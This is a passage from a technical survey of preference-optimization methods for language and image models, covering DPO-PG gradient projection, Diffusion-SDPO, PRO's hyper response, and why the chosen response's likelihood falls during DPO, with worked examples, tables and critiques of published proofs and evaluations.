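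A fault in the evaluation could also explain the uncalibrated DPO model's low scores. The uncalibrated DPO and DDRO models have identical scores on ARC, MMLU-Pro and BBH, as two broken models might if they always picked the same option. DDRO also scored zero on both mathematics benchmarks, but the DPO model scored 37.6% on GSM8K, about as well as the healthy models. That would be surprising if likelihood displacement had ruined it.

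The results for Pythia-2.8B are more informative because the gains are moderate and appear across several losses. DPO, SimPO and IPO each gained about 2 points. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of open-ended requests, the calibrated DPO model beat the uncalibrated one 70.6% of the time. Calibrating DIL-BCE, which already kept its ratio inside the band, gave a win rate of 51.4%. On Qwen2.5-7B, most changes were under half a point, while the standard errors of the individual benchmarks ranged from about 0.5 to 3 points.

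DDRO on Pythia-2.8B is the clearest case in which calibration did not help. Calibration brought its ratio into the band, but its average score dropped by 1.35 points. The uncalibrated score had been the highest for any loss on that model, with or without calibration.

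## Projecting the gradient so that the preferred response cannot fall

Reward calibration adjusts the update weights using running averages of the gradient lengths, whereas a projection computes them at every step from the current gradients. The projection starts from a desired step and subtracts just enough of one of the two gradients to meet a condition, for example that the rejected response must not become more likely. The result therefore still has the form $d_w\,g_w - d_l\,g_l$ and can be compared with the disentanglement band like any other update.

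### The DPO-PG update

In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) developed DPO-PG (DPO-Projected Gradient) for an experiment on how models whose chosen responses become less likely differ from models whose chosen responses become more likely. They needed a method that reliably made chosen responses more likely. It also had to lower the DPO loss about as far as DPO does, because otherwise one could argue that the model had not learned the preferences.

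They first tried DPO-Positive and Cal-DPO on about 100,000 preference pairs for up to five passes. Despite extensive tuning, they found no setting of either method that reliably met both requirements. DPO-Positive widened the margin less than DPO did, and Cal-DPO did not consistently prevent the chosen response's likelihood from falling.

DPO-PG starts from the step that plain fine-tuning on the chosen response would take, which is a multiple of $g_w$. If that step would also raise the rejected response, DPO-PG subtracts the part that lies along $g_l$:

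$$\Delta\theta = \eta\left(g_w - \frac{\max(0,\ \langle g_w, g_l\rangle)}{\|g_l\|^2}\; g_l\right)$$

In training, the two gradients are averages over a batch. Each step works as follows:

```
for each batch of preference pairs:
    G_w = gradient of the average chosen log-probability
    G_l = gradient of the average rejected log-probability
    a = inner_product(G_w, G_l)
    if a > 0:
        v = G_w - (a / inner_product(G_l, G_l)) * G_l
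    else:
        v = G_w
    parameters = parameters + learning_rate * v
```

In the earlier example, the chosen gradient is (1, 0) and the rejected gradient is (2, 1). Their inner product is 2 and the squared length of the rejected gradient is 5, so DPO-PG subtracts 2/5 of the rejected gradient, or (0.8, 0.4), from the chosen gradient. This leaves a step of (0.2, -0.4), whose inner product is 0.2 with the chosen gradient and 0.4 - 0.4 = 0 with the rejected gradient. The chosen response therefore gains 0.2 and the rejected one does not change, whereas DPO would have lowered them by 1 and 3 respectively.

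This step is the closest to the fine-tuning step among all steps that, to first order, do not raise the rejected response. Fine-tuning alone would have raised the chosen response by 1 and the rejected one by 2.

### Three guarantees for a small step

The proofs need only the first-order estimate. Suppose first that the inner product is positive. Taking the inner product of the step with each gradient in turn gives

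$$\Delta s_w \approx \eta\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \frac{\langle g_w, g_l\rangle^2}{\|g_l\|^2}\right) = \eta\,\|g_w\|^2\,(1-\rho^2)$$

$$\Delta s_l \approx \eta\left(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \frac{\langle g_w, g_l\rangle}{\|g_l\|^2}\,\|g_l\|^2\right) = 0$$

where $\rho$ is again the cosine between the gradients. The first change is positive whenever $\rho$ is below 1, so a small enough step makes the chosen response more likely. If the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, the projection removes everything and the parameters do not move. The printed proof overlooks this case, which is unlikely to arise in a large model.

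If the inner product is zero or negative, the step is $\eta\,g_w$. This step changes the log-likelihood of the chosen response by $\eta\|g_w\|^2$, which is positive, and that of the rejected response by $\eta\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$, which is zero or negative.

The third guarantee is that the DPO loss falls. For one pair, the loss is $f(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is $\beta$ times the amount by which the margin exceeds the reference model's, and its slope is $f'(z) = -\sigma(-z)$. A small step therefore changes the loss by

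$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \beta\, f'(z)\,\big(\Delta s_w - \Delta s_l\big)$$

The first two guarantees make the bracket positive, and $f'(z)$ is always negative, so the loss falls. The argument works for any loss that decreases as the margin grows. Won and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their printed proof, but through two sign errors that cancel. They omit the minus sign that comes from using negative log-likelihoods, then give the two inner products the opposite signs to those they proved in the preceding theorems.

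For the example pair at the start of training with $\beta = 0.1$, DPO-PG changes the loss by -0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = -0.01 in units of the learning rate. An update of $g_w - g_l$ would change it by -0.1, ten times as much, because it widens the margin by 2 instead of 0.2.

The guarantee for the rejected response is weaker than the one for the chosen response. A short enough step raises a log-probability if its first-order change is positive, but if that change is exactly zero, the direction depends on curvature, however short the step. In a model whose scores are linear in its parameters, curvature can only lower the rejected log-probability, because log-probabilities are concave in the scores. In a deep network, curvature could raise or lower it. The error shrinks with the square of the step length, so it should be small at the learning rates common in preference training.

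### Likelihood and loss during training

Won and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on two datasets, Magpie-Pro and Magpie-G27. Magpie-Pro is a public set of instructions with paired responses. For Magpie-G27, they had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model write five answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. They started from the base models and ran one pass of supervised fine-tuning, then five passes of preference training with 64 pairs per batch and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

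For both models and both datasets, DPO-PG raised the log-probability of the chosen responses and lowered or maintained that of the rejected ones. Under DPO, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell throughout training. The DPO loss, computed with $\beta = 0.1$ only as a measurement, also fell in all DPO-PG runs.

These curves are better evidence than the proofs that the method works over a whole run, because they include long-range effects, large batches and an optimizer that the proofs do not cover. But they don't fully settle whether DPO-PG meets the second original requirement. The loss plot shows only DPO-PG, so we can't tell whether its loss fell as far as it does under DPO, which is the standard DPO-Positive failed to meet.

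### The upper edge of the band

When the inner product is positive, DPO-PG gives the chosen gradient a weight of 1 and the rejected gradient a weight of $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle / \|g_l\|^2$. The ratio of the weights is

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = \frac{\|g_l\|^2}{\langle g_w, g_l\rangle} = \frac{r}{\rho}$$

where $r$ is the length of the rejected gradient relative to the chosen one. This is exactly the upper limit of the disentanglement band, 2.5 for the example pair. DPO-PG thus weakens the push on the rejected response as far as it can without letting that response rise.

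Chen and colleagues recommend the centre of the band because the actual ratio fluctuates from step to step. At the upper edge, any error that makes the ratio too high raises the likelihood of the rejected response. But the upper edge also protects the chosen response more than any other point in the band. At a cosine of 0.9, the ratio could be 19% too low before the chosen response's likelihood began to fall. The upper edge is therefore a sensible choice for someone whose main concern is the chosen response.

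Projection slows progress when the gradients align closely. The projected update achieves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of fine-tuning's gain, which is 36% at a cosine of 0.8 and 19% at 0.9. The normalized update at the centre of the band achieves even less, 20% and 10%, but it also lowers the likelihood of the rejected response.

DPO-PG almost never directly lowers the likelihood of the rejected response. While the gradients conflict, the entire increase in the margin comes from raising the chosen response's log-probability, which cannot exceed zero. If the chosen response starts at -50 and the rejected one does not change, the margin can grow by at most 50. DPO has no such limit because the rejected log-probability can fall indefinitely.

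### Changing the DPO step as little as possible

A different projection starts from the DPO step, $g_w - g_l$, and looks for the closest step that does not lower the chosen response. If the DPO step already raises that response, nothing changes. Otherwise the projection removes the component of the DPO step that lies along $g_w$:

$$v = (g_w - g_l) - \frac{\langle g_w - g_l,\ g_w\rangle}{\|g_w\|^2}\,g_w = \frac{\langle g_w, g_l\rangle}{\|g_w\|^2}\,g_w - g_l$$

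This step is orthogonal to $g_w$, so the log-likelihood of the chosen response does not change to first order. The log-likelihood of the rejected response falls by $\|g_l\|^2(1-\rho^2)$. For the example pair, the projection changes the DPO step from (-1, -1) to (0, -1).

Another way to protect the chosen response is to keep $g_w$ as it is and shrink the rejected gradient by a factor $\lambda$. The step $g_w - \lambda g_l$ changes the chosen response by $\|g_w\|^2 - \lambda\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$, which is not negative as long as

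$$\lambda \le \lambda^* = \frac{\|g_w\|^2}{\langle g_w, g_l\rangle}$$

At the limit, the two approaches agree on the direction. Taking $1/\lambda^*$ out of the projected step gives

$$v = \frac{1}{\lambda^*}\,g_w - g_l = \frac{1}{\lambda^*}\,\big(g_w - \lambda^* g_l\big)$$

The projected step therefore points in the same direction as the step with the shrunken rejected gradient, but is $1/\lambda^*$ times as long. In the example, $\lambda^*$ is one half and the step with the shrunken gradient is (0, -0.5). Both steps have a weight ratio of $1/\lambda^* = \rho r$, the lower limit of the band.

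The five possible updates for the example pair compare as follows:

| Update | Step | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | $d_w/d_l$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | (-1, -1) | -1 | -3 | +2 | 1 |
| Closest safe step to DPO | (0, -1) | 0 | -1 | +1 | 2 |
| DPO with the rejected gradient halved | (0, -0.5) | 0 | -0.5 | +0.5 | 2 |
| DPO-PG | (0.2, -0.4) | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | 2.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen response | (1, 0) | +1 | +2 | -1 | no limit |

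The two projections also differ in which pairs they affect. DPO-PG changes the step whenever the inner product is positive, while the minimal projection changes it only when DPO would lower the chosen response. If the preference is reversed, the two gradients swap roles and DPO raises both responses. The minimal projection leaves that step unchanged because the chosen response does not fall. DPO-PG replaces it with (0, 1), which raises the chosen response by 1 and leaves the rejected one unchanged.

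### Diffusion-SDPO

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, applied the limit on $\lambda$ to image generators. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. It is trained to predict the noise added to an image. In preference training, the prediction error replaces the negative log-probability, so a lower error on an image corresponds to a higher likelihood. When they trained with ordinary Diffusion-DPO, the errors on both the preferred and the rejected images tended to grow while the margin between them widened. After prolonged training, the generated images had oversaturated colours and texture artefacts.

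Computing $\lambda^*$ exactly requires the gradients of both errors with respect to all the parameters. Fu and colleagues avoid this with the chain rule. A parameter gradient is the gradient with respect to the model's output, multiplied by a matrix that describes how the output responds to the parameters. They drop the matrices and use only the output gradients. For a squared error, the output gradient is simply the difference between the predicted noise and the true noise, which training has to compute anyway. With $e_w$ and $e_l$ for these differences on the preferred and rejected images, the factor is

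$$\lambda_{\text{safe}} = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\|e_w\|^2}{\langle e_w, e_l\rangle}$$

The slack $\mu$, between 0 and 1, tightens the limit to compensate for the missing matrices. If the fraction is 1.25 and $\mu$ is 0.6, the rejected gradient is halved. The factor never exceeds 1, and it equals 1 when the inner product is zero or negative. As in reward calibration, the factor changes the gradient but not the value of the loss.

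The shortcut suits images because both images in a pair have the same shape and the method adds the same noise to each at the same stage, so their errors can be multiplied entry by entry. Two text responses usually differ in length, and their positions don't correspond in this way. The closest equivalent for text would be the gradients of the output layer, which Chen and colleagues use to estimate gradient lengths.

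On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open image generator, the shortcut gave nearly the same results as the parameter gradients at much lower cost. PickScore and HPS V2 are models that estimate which images people would prefer:

| Training method | PickScore | HPS V2 | Seconds per step | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.2743 | 183 | 57.0 |
| Fixed $\lambda$ | 0.2158 | 0.2803 | 183 | 57.0 |
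| $\lambda$ from parameter gradients | 0.2176 | 0.2828 | 314 | 63.3 |
| $\lambda$ from output gradients | 0.2174 | 0.2827 | 184 | 57.1 |

Weakening the push on the rejected image by a fixed factor produced about 70% of the gain in HPS V2, so adapting the factor to each pair accounted for the smaller part. Uniform weights produced a similar share of the benefit in the GAW-PO experiments on text.

Comparison with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images complicates the picture further. ImageReward is another model of human preferences, and SDXL is a larger image generator:

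| | SD 1.5, HPS V2 | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, HPS V2 | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.2697 | -0.047 | 0.2900 | 0.905 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.2838 | 0.662 | 0.2883 | 0.853 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2743 | 0.171 | 0.2927 | 1.016 |
| Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 0.2827 | 0.621 | 0.2938 | 1.033 |

On SD 1.5, the safeguard greatly improved Diffusion-DPO, but plain fine-tuning scored slightly higher on both measures. On SDXL, fine-tuning made the model worse, so it cannot explain the safeguard's small gains there.

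The slack settings may explain why the method resembles fine-tuning on SD 1.5. Fu and colleagues used $\mu = 0.9$ there, which reduces the rejected gradient to a tenth of the estimated limit. If the estimate were exact, the ratio $d_w/d_l$ would be ten times the lower limit of the band and would exceed the upper limit at any cosine above 0.32. The rejected images should then become more likely too. This fits their training curves, where the error on both the preferred and the rejected images fell with the safeguard. With a large slack, the method therefore not only keeps the preferred image from getting worse but also stops suppressing the rejected one.

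They also added the safeguard to two other preference methods. On SD 1.5, the version with the safeguard beat the version without it in 68.9% of comparisons for DMPO and 52.0% for DSPO, averaged over five automatic scorers. DSPO had less to gain because it already gives the preferred image more weight as training goes on. On Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images, the safeguard raised DPO's score on DPG-Bench from 83.78 to 84.84. DPG-Bench tests how closely images follow their prompts. All these results come from automatic scorers, several of which imitate human preferences, rather than from human judges.

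The best slack was 0.9 for Diffusion-DPO and DMPO on SD 1.5, 0.2 for DSPO on SD 1.5, and 0.6 for all three losses on SDXL. Performance changed little over a wide range around each of these values. Fu and colleagues suggest raising the slack if the error on preferred images rises early in training, and lowering it if the margin stops growing.

### Averages over a batch

DPO-PG's guarantees apply to the average chosen and the average rejected log-probability in a batch. Individual chosen responses can still become less likely, and the DPO loss can rise. Consider a batch of two pairs, where the last column is the factor by which DPO would scale each pair's gradient:

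| | Chosen gradient | Rejected gradient | DPO's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.1 |
| Pair B | (-1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 |

The averages, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles, so DPO-PG takes the step (1, 0). The average chosen log-probability rises by 1 and the average rejected one does not change. But the chosen log-probability rises by 3 for pair A and falls by 1 for pair B. The DPO loss depends mostly on pair B, because the model already ranks pair A correctly by a wide margin. The average loss therefore rises by $0.1\beta$ in units of the learning rate.

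This can happen because DPO-PG drops DPO's per-pair factor, $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, which gives more weight to pairs the model has not yet learned. On the first step after supervised fine-tuning, the factor is one half for every pair, so the guarantee about the loss covers the whole batch. The guarantee weakens as the factors become more unequal. Projecting separately for each pair would require two gradients per pair and would not fully solve the problem, because the steps for other pairs could still interfere.

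Won and colleagues describe DPO-PG as free of hyperparameters, which is true in the sense that it adds none and removes $\beta$. But $\beta$ and the reference model limit how far DPO moves the model from its starting point. In DPO-PG, only the learning rate and the length of training do this. DPO's updates shrink as the margin widens, whereas DPO-PG's shrink only as the chosen responses approach the highest likelihood the model can give them. Over many passes through the data, the model could memorize those responses.

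When the inner product is zero or negative, the update is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and the rejected ones have no influence. This case may be rare. Yang and colleagues found a positive inner product for most individual pairs, and averaging over a batch should favour what the responses have in common, such as grammar and formatting. If so, the two average gradients will usually conflict, and DPO-PG will usually project.

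### Optimizers and memory

The proofs assume plain gradient descent, but the experiments used RMSprop, which rescales each parameter's gradient much as Adam does. Won and colleagues project the gradient first and then pass the result to the optimizer. On the first step, the optimizer moves every parameter the same distance, so the projected step (0.2, -0.4) becomes a multiple of (1, -1). This raises the chosen and rejected responses equally, so the margin does not grow.

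The chosen response can also lose its protection. With a chosen gradient of (2, 1) and a rejected gradient of (3, 1), the projected step is (-0.1, 0.3), which raises the chosen response by 0.1. If RMSprop rescales that step to (-1, 1), it lowers the chosen response by 1. These are extreme cases with two parameters, and the training curves suggest that they do not dominate in a real model. Still, the guarantee implied by the method's title does not fully hold with RMSprop. Gradient clipping, which the method also allows, is harmless because it shortens the step without changing its direction.

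One remedy would be to include the optimizer's rescaling factors in the projection. If the optimizer multiplies the gradient by positive factors $D$, one per parameter, the multiple of $g_l$ to subtract is $\langle g_w, D g_l\rangle / \langle g_l, D g_l\rangle$. To first order, the rescaled step then leaves the likelihood of the rejected response unchanged and cannot lower that of the chosen one.

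DPO-PG also needs two separate gradients per step, whereas DPO needs only their weighted difference, which a single backward pass can produce. This need not double the arithmetic, because each pass covers only half the responses. The main added requirement is memory to hold the second gradient until the projection is done. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is about 14 gigabytes, which developers can spread over several processors. But DPO-PG does not need the reference model, which takes up the same amount of memory.

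### Textbook projection and gradient surgery

DPO-PG projects the direction of each step, under a condition that it recomputes from the current gradients. It differs from standard projected gradient descent, which keeps the parameters within a fixed set by moving them to the nearest point in the set after each step. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) uses the standard method for preference training, keeping the parameters inside a ball of fixed radius.

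The textbook method ends every step inside the allowed set, whatever happened before. DPO-PG keeps no record of the initial log-probabilities, so if curvature or the optimizer lets the rejected response's log-probability drift upward, nothing in the method pushes it back down. DPO-Positive and Cal-DPO do counteract such drift, because their losses compare the current log-probabilities with those of the reference model.

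Both kinds of projection pick the nearest allowed choice, and which choice is nearest depends on how distance is measured. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) points out that the textbook method uses straight-line distance, which fits probabilities poorly. RMSprop creates a similar mismatch in DPO-PG because it rescales each coordinate after the projection, which amounts to using a different measure of distance.

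Gradient surgery, or PCGrad, is a more closely related technique from multi-task learning, in which one model learns several tasks at once. Two tasks conflict when the inner product of their gradients is negative, so that a step that improves one worsens the other. PCGrad removes the component of each task's gradient that opposes the other task, then adds the results. *DORA* (2026) uses it in a system that decides which parts of an image a vision model can skip. One component sets how much to skip and another selects the parts, and gradient surgery reconciles their effects on their shared parameters.

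To apply this to a preference pair, treat raising the chosen response as one task, with gradient $g_w$, and lowering the rejected response as the other, with gradient $-g_l$. These tasks conflict exactly when $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is positive. Surgery on the first task gives

$$g_w - \frac{\langle g_w, g_l\rangle}{\|g_l\|^2}\,g_l$$

which is the DPO-PG step. Surgery on the second gives

$$-g_l + \frac{\langle g_w, g_l\rangle}{\|g_w\|^2}\,g_w$$

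which is the minimal projection of the DPO step in the cases where DPO would lower the chosen response. DPO-PG is therefore one half of gradient surgery, and the rule behind Diffusion-SDPO points in the direction of the other half.

The full technique adds the two. For the example pair, the sum is (0.2, -0.4) + (0, -1) = (0.2, -1.4), which raises the chosen response by 0.2 and lowers the rejected one by 1. The weight ratio is 3/1.4, or about 2.14, and the ratio lies inside the band for any pair with a positive cosine below 1. When the tasks do not conflict, the sum is the ordinary DPO direction, so the rejected response keeps its influence where DPO-PG would ignore it. In theory, the combination avoids the main weakness of each half without requiring any additional gradients. It would still have the same problems with batches and optimizers.

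Several later methods for language models use projection to keep training objectives from interfering with one another. *OrthAlign* (2025) trains on preference objectives in sequence and restricts each new update to directions orthogonal to those that mattered for earlier objectives. *ORPG* (2026) projects the gradients of separate rewards when they conflict. In its measurements, individual updates could conflict even when the average cosine within a training step was positive, so an average like the one in DPO-PG can hide interference.

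Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, rank the objectives by priority and build perpendicular directions from their gradients, starting with the most important. However, their formula for rewriting the combined gradient in these directions returns the same gradient, because it already lies in the space the directions span. Only a later step, which limits how far the update may go along each direction, changes the combined gradient.

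GAW-PO, by Dutulescu and colleagues, is a later, closely related method for preference pairs. It weights each rejected token separately, so it can distinguish harmless tokens from harmful ones within a response, which DPO-PG cannot. But its fixed weights only reduce the interference, so the likelihood of the chosen response can still fall.

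## Whether keeping the likelihood up makes a better model

The losses and projections described so far are meant to correct a fall in the preferred response's likelihood. The usual goal, stated in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix it* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2026), is for the new model to give the preferred response a higher probability than the original model did, and the dispreferred response a lower one. Other researchers argue that developers should expect the preferred response's likelihood to fall somewhat, or even that the fall accompanies useful learning.

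### Why the starting point makes a fall likely

DPO often follows supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues showed in 2024 that this order alone can produce a decline. Take many responses sampled from the reference model and divide each one's probability after DPO by its probability before. Both models' probabilities add up to one, so these ratios average exactly 1. But logarithms fall faster than they rise: a ratio of 0.5 costs 0.69, while a ratio of 1.5 gains only 0.41. The average log-ratio is therefore negative as soon as the two models differ:

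$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\right) \le 0$$

If fine-tuning has taught the reference model to write just like whoever wrote the chosen responses, those responses resemble the model's own samples. Any change DPO then makes to the model's distribution can only lower their average log-probability.

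Fine-tuning rarely works that well, and a short extension of the calculation covers the general case. If the chosen responses follow a distribution $p$, their average log-ratio is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The second term cannot be negative, so the average can rise by at most the first term. The first term is at most $\log 2 - \tfrac12$, or about 0.19, if a judge picks the better of two samples from the reference model, but it can be far larger if a different model wrote the chosen responses.

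The limit applies to fresh responses, and a model can exceed it on its training responses by memorizing them. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, a fine-tuning term raised the log-probability of the models' own refusals by more than 20, and most of that rise probably came from memorization.

The argument does not cover every fall in likelihood. DPO lowered the likelihood of the chosen summaries on Llama 3 8B even though Yuan and colleagues had not first fine-tuned the model on them. The argument also gives no reason to think a fall is harmless, since the average log-ratio is equally negative whether DPO has ruined the model or improved it, provided the change is equally large.

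### A loss that leaves the level undetermined

Another explanation is that the fall in likelihood is an accident of how developers compute the loss. Kim and colleagues had shown that a model that minimizes the DPO loss still minimizes it after one multiplies its probabilities for all the responses in the data by a common factor and distributes the remaining probability in any way. If the responses in the data hold 30% of the probability, the factor can be anything from just above 0 to just below 3.3.

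Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination and trace it to one part of the loss. They begin with an idealized DPO loss that averages over all pairs of responses from a sampling distribution $\mu$, including pairs that nobody has labelled. This loss splits into two parts, which one can write, up to a constant, as

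$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\left[\log\cosh\frac{\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2)}{2}\right]$$

Here $s(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a random competitor, minus one half, and $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. The first part raises the log-probability of responses that usually win and lowers that of responses that usually lose. The second part is a regularizer that is zero when two responses have equal rewards and grows as their rewards separate. It grows the same way whichever reward is higher, so it needs no preference labels.

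When the regularizer covers every response, it penalizes a joint fall in the chosen and rejected likelihoods, because that fall separates both from all the other responses. Standard DPO evaluates the regularizer only on the labelled pairs, which removes this penalty. Guo and colleagues suggest that the likelihoods then drift down through forgetting, because both responses start out much more likely than meaningless text and nothing in the loss raises them again once the margin is wide. They argue for this forgetting explanation but do not test it.

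They prove that, with the full regularizer, any optimal model gives all unlabelled responses the same probability ratio $C$ relative to the reference model. The ratio is above $C$ for favoured responses and below $C$ for disfavoured ones. If a prompt has only one pair, the chosen response therefore has the highest ratio. The ratios average 1 over the reference model's samples, so the chosen response must end up more likely than it was under the reference model.

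Nobody can compute the full regularizer, so the PRO method treats all unlabelled responses as a single "hyper response". Its probability is 1 minus the sum of the labelled responses' probabilities, which training already computes. For answers of ordinary length, the hyper response's probability is almost exactly 1 under both models, so its reward stays near zero and serves as a fixed point of comparison.

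The example from the beginning, where DPO could not distinguish two outcomes with the same margin, shows the effect. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalties for separating each response from the hyper response are:

| Change in chosen and rejected | Penalty for chosen | Penalty for rejected |
|---|---|---|
| -10 and -23 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| +10 and -3 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The first part of the loss is the same in both cases, so PRO favours the second case. If the two responses have equal weight, then at the optimum for long answers, half of the increase in the margin comes from a rise in the chosen response's log-probability and half from a fall in the rejected response's.

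Guo and colleagues report that PRO mitigates underdetermination and performs comparably to DPO or better, so preventing the fall in preferred responses' likelihood need not make a model worse. However, the hyper response fixes only the total probability of the unlabelled responses, so a harmful one could still become more likely as others become less likely. Guo and colleagues consider this unlikely to matter because most unlabelled responses start with extremely low probabilities, but the squeezing effect concerns the few that start with higher ones.

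### Learning varied preferences

Won and colleagues interpret the fall as a result of what the model learns. They describe training as a Bayesian update: the reference model is the starting belief, and the trained model is the belief after receiving some information, such as "the answer should be safe". The differential information distribution (DID) is the distribution over texts that carry this information. They prove that it equals the ratio of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to add up to one:

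$$q(y) = \frac{\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y')/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}$$

They then look at its entropy, which is low when nearly all the probability is on a few texts and high when it is spread over many. Learning one person's birthplace should favour a few texts, while learning to be helpful, safe and well written should favour a great variety, so in that case the DID should have high entropy. Won and colleagues claim that this second kind of learning spreads the model's probability more broadly, away from the answers that used to be likely. Chosen responses are often close to those answers, so they become less likely.

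The formula for the DID is proven, and so is the claim that DPO's reward is the only one that recovers the target model when the preferences encode the DID, given enough data to cover the possible responses. The link between entropy and spreading is supported only by a qualitative argument, as Won and colleagues acknowledge, and the idea that varied preferences have high entropy is a hypothesis.

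A reference model with three possible responses and probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 shows where the unproved link can fail. Its entropy is 0.64. The table raises these probabilities to different powers and rescales them:

| Update | New probabilities | DID | DID entropy | Average log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out (power 0.5) | 0.59, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.15, 0.42, 0.42 | 1.01 | -0.10 |
| Sharpen mildly (power 1.5) | 0.92, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.59, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.97 | -0.07 |
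| Sharpen strongly (power 3) | 0.996, 0.002, 0.002 | 0.97, 0.015, 0.015 | 0.16 | -0.61 |

According to the claim, spreading should give the DID a higher entropy than the reference model, and sharpening should give it a lower one. The first and last rows fit this, but mild sharpening also produces a high entropy. This is because any unchanged model has a ratio of 1 for every response, so its DID is completely even and has the highest possible entropy. High DID entropy can therefore mean either that the model learned varied preferences or that it changed very little.

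The last column gives the average log-ratio over samples from the reference model, which is negative in every row. Won and colleagues assume in their theorem that the chosen responses are such samples. Under that assumption, the chosen responses' average log-probability falls whether the model spreads out or sharpens. Which responses fall still depends on the type of update. The most likely response loses probability when the model spreads out and gains it when the model sharpens.

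In the revised version from October 2025, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information Distribution*, trace the likelihood changes to a power-law relation instead, and use entropy mainly to explain downstream performance. The first version had already introduced the relation. It connects the target model $\pi^*$ to the distribution $\pi_l$ that supplies the rejected responses. In logarithms, it is

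$$\log \pi_l(y) = (1+\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \beta\log \pi^*(y) + \text{constant}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and the spread-out model as the target, the ideal rejected responses follow the probabilities in the mild-sharpening row. The favourite answer then appears more often among the rejected responses than among the chosen ones, so DPO lowers its likelihood. This explanation depends on how the rejected responses differ from the reference model's own output.

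### DPO-PG and DPO on two kinds of test

Won and colleagues tested whether spreading helps by comparing DPO, which lowered the likelihood of the chosen responses, with DPO-PG, whose projected update raised it. They evaluated open-ended answers on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers to difficult requests with those of a baseline, and on WildBench, which uses requests from real users. They also used eight question-answering benchmarks, including GSM8K. Most of these cover science, common sense or general knowledge.

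DPO did better on the open-ended requests. They ran it with four values of $\beta$, and the Arena-Hard win rates, in per cent, were:

| Model and dataset | DPO, best of four | DPO, mean of four | DPO-PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Pro | 23.4 | 21.1 | 19.6 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-G27 | 30.0 | 27.5 | 24.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Magpie-Pro | 36.7 | 34.8 | 24.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Magpie-G27 | 40.8 | 37.9 | 31.2 |

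All 16 DPO runs also beat the corresponding DPO-PG run on WildBench, and the best DPO run in each group of four led by 17 to 25 rating points. The 95% confidence intervals extend roughly 10 to 18 points in each direction, so the consistent lead across runs is more convincing than any single difference.

DPO-PG ranked higher on question answering. Won and colleagues summarize these results by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a method 1 for first place on a benchmark, one half for second and so on, and averages these scores across benchmarks. A method that wins by a tenth of a point scores the same as one that wins by ten points, so this measure cannot show how much knowledge or accuracy the models gained.

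The best-of-four column favours DPO because it takes the best of four DPO runs, each with a different $\beta$, and compares it with a single DPO-PG run. Won and colleagues also saved a checkpoint after each of the five passes and kept the one with the highest Arena-Hard win rate according to a small judge model, so DPO had 20 candidates and DPO-PG had five. A larger model judged the final comparison on the same benchmark. The mean-of-four column removes the advantage from choosing $\beta$, and the gap shrinks from 3.8 to 1.5 points for Mistral on Magpie-Pro. For Gemma it stays at 7 to 10 points, which is too large for selection to explain.

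DPO-PG may also have needed more training. Its best checkpoint came after the fifth and last pass in three of the four settings, and after the fourth in the other. No DPO run peaked after the fifth pass, and six of the 16 peaked after the first. Both methods used the same learning rate, so a higher rate or a longer run for DPO-PG might have narrowed the gap.

Won and colleagues trained each configuration with one seed, so the confidence intervals cover uncertainty in the evaluation but not how much the results would vary across training runs. The difference was in the same direction in four settings, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall direction on open-ended requests, though it could account for part of the small gap on Magpie-Pro with Mistral.

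A more basic difficulty is that DPO-PG raises the likelihood of the chosen response and almost never lowers that of the rejected one. Either difference from DPO could explain its lower scores on open-ended requests. The paper's first version lacks a useful control, plain fine-tuning on the chosen responses. If fine-tuning had matched DPO-PG on both kinds of test, the results would be better evidence about fine-tuning than about preference learning with a high chosen likelihood. The Arena-Hard tables in that version also omit the starting model, so they don't show whether DPO-PG improved on it.

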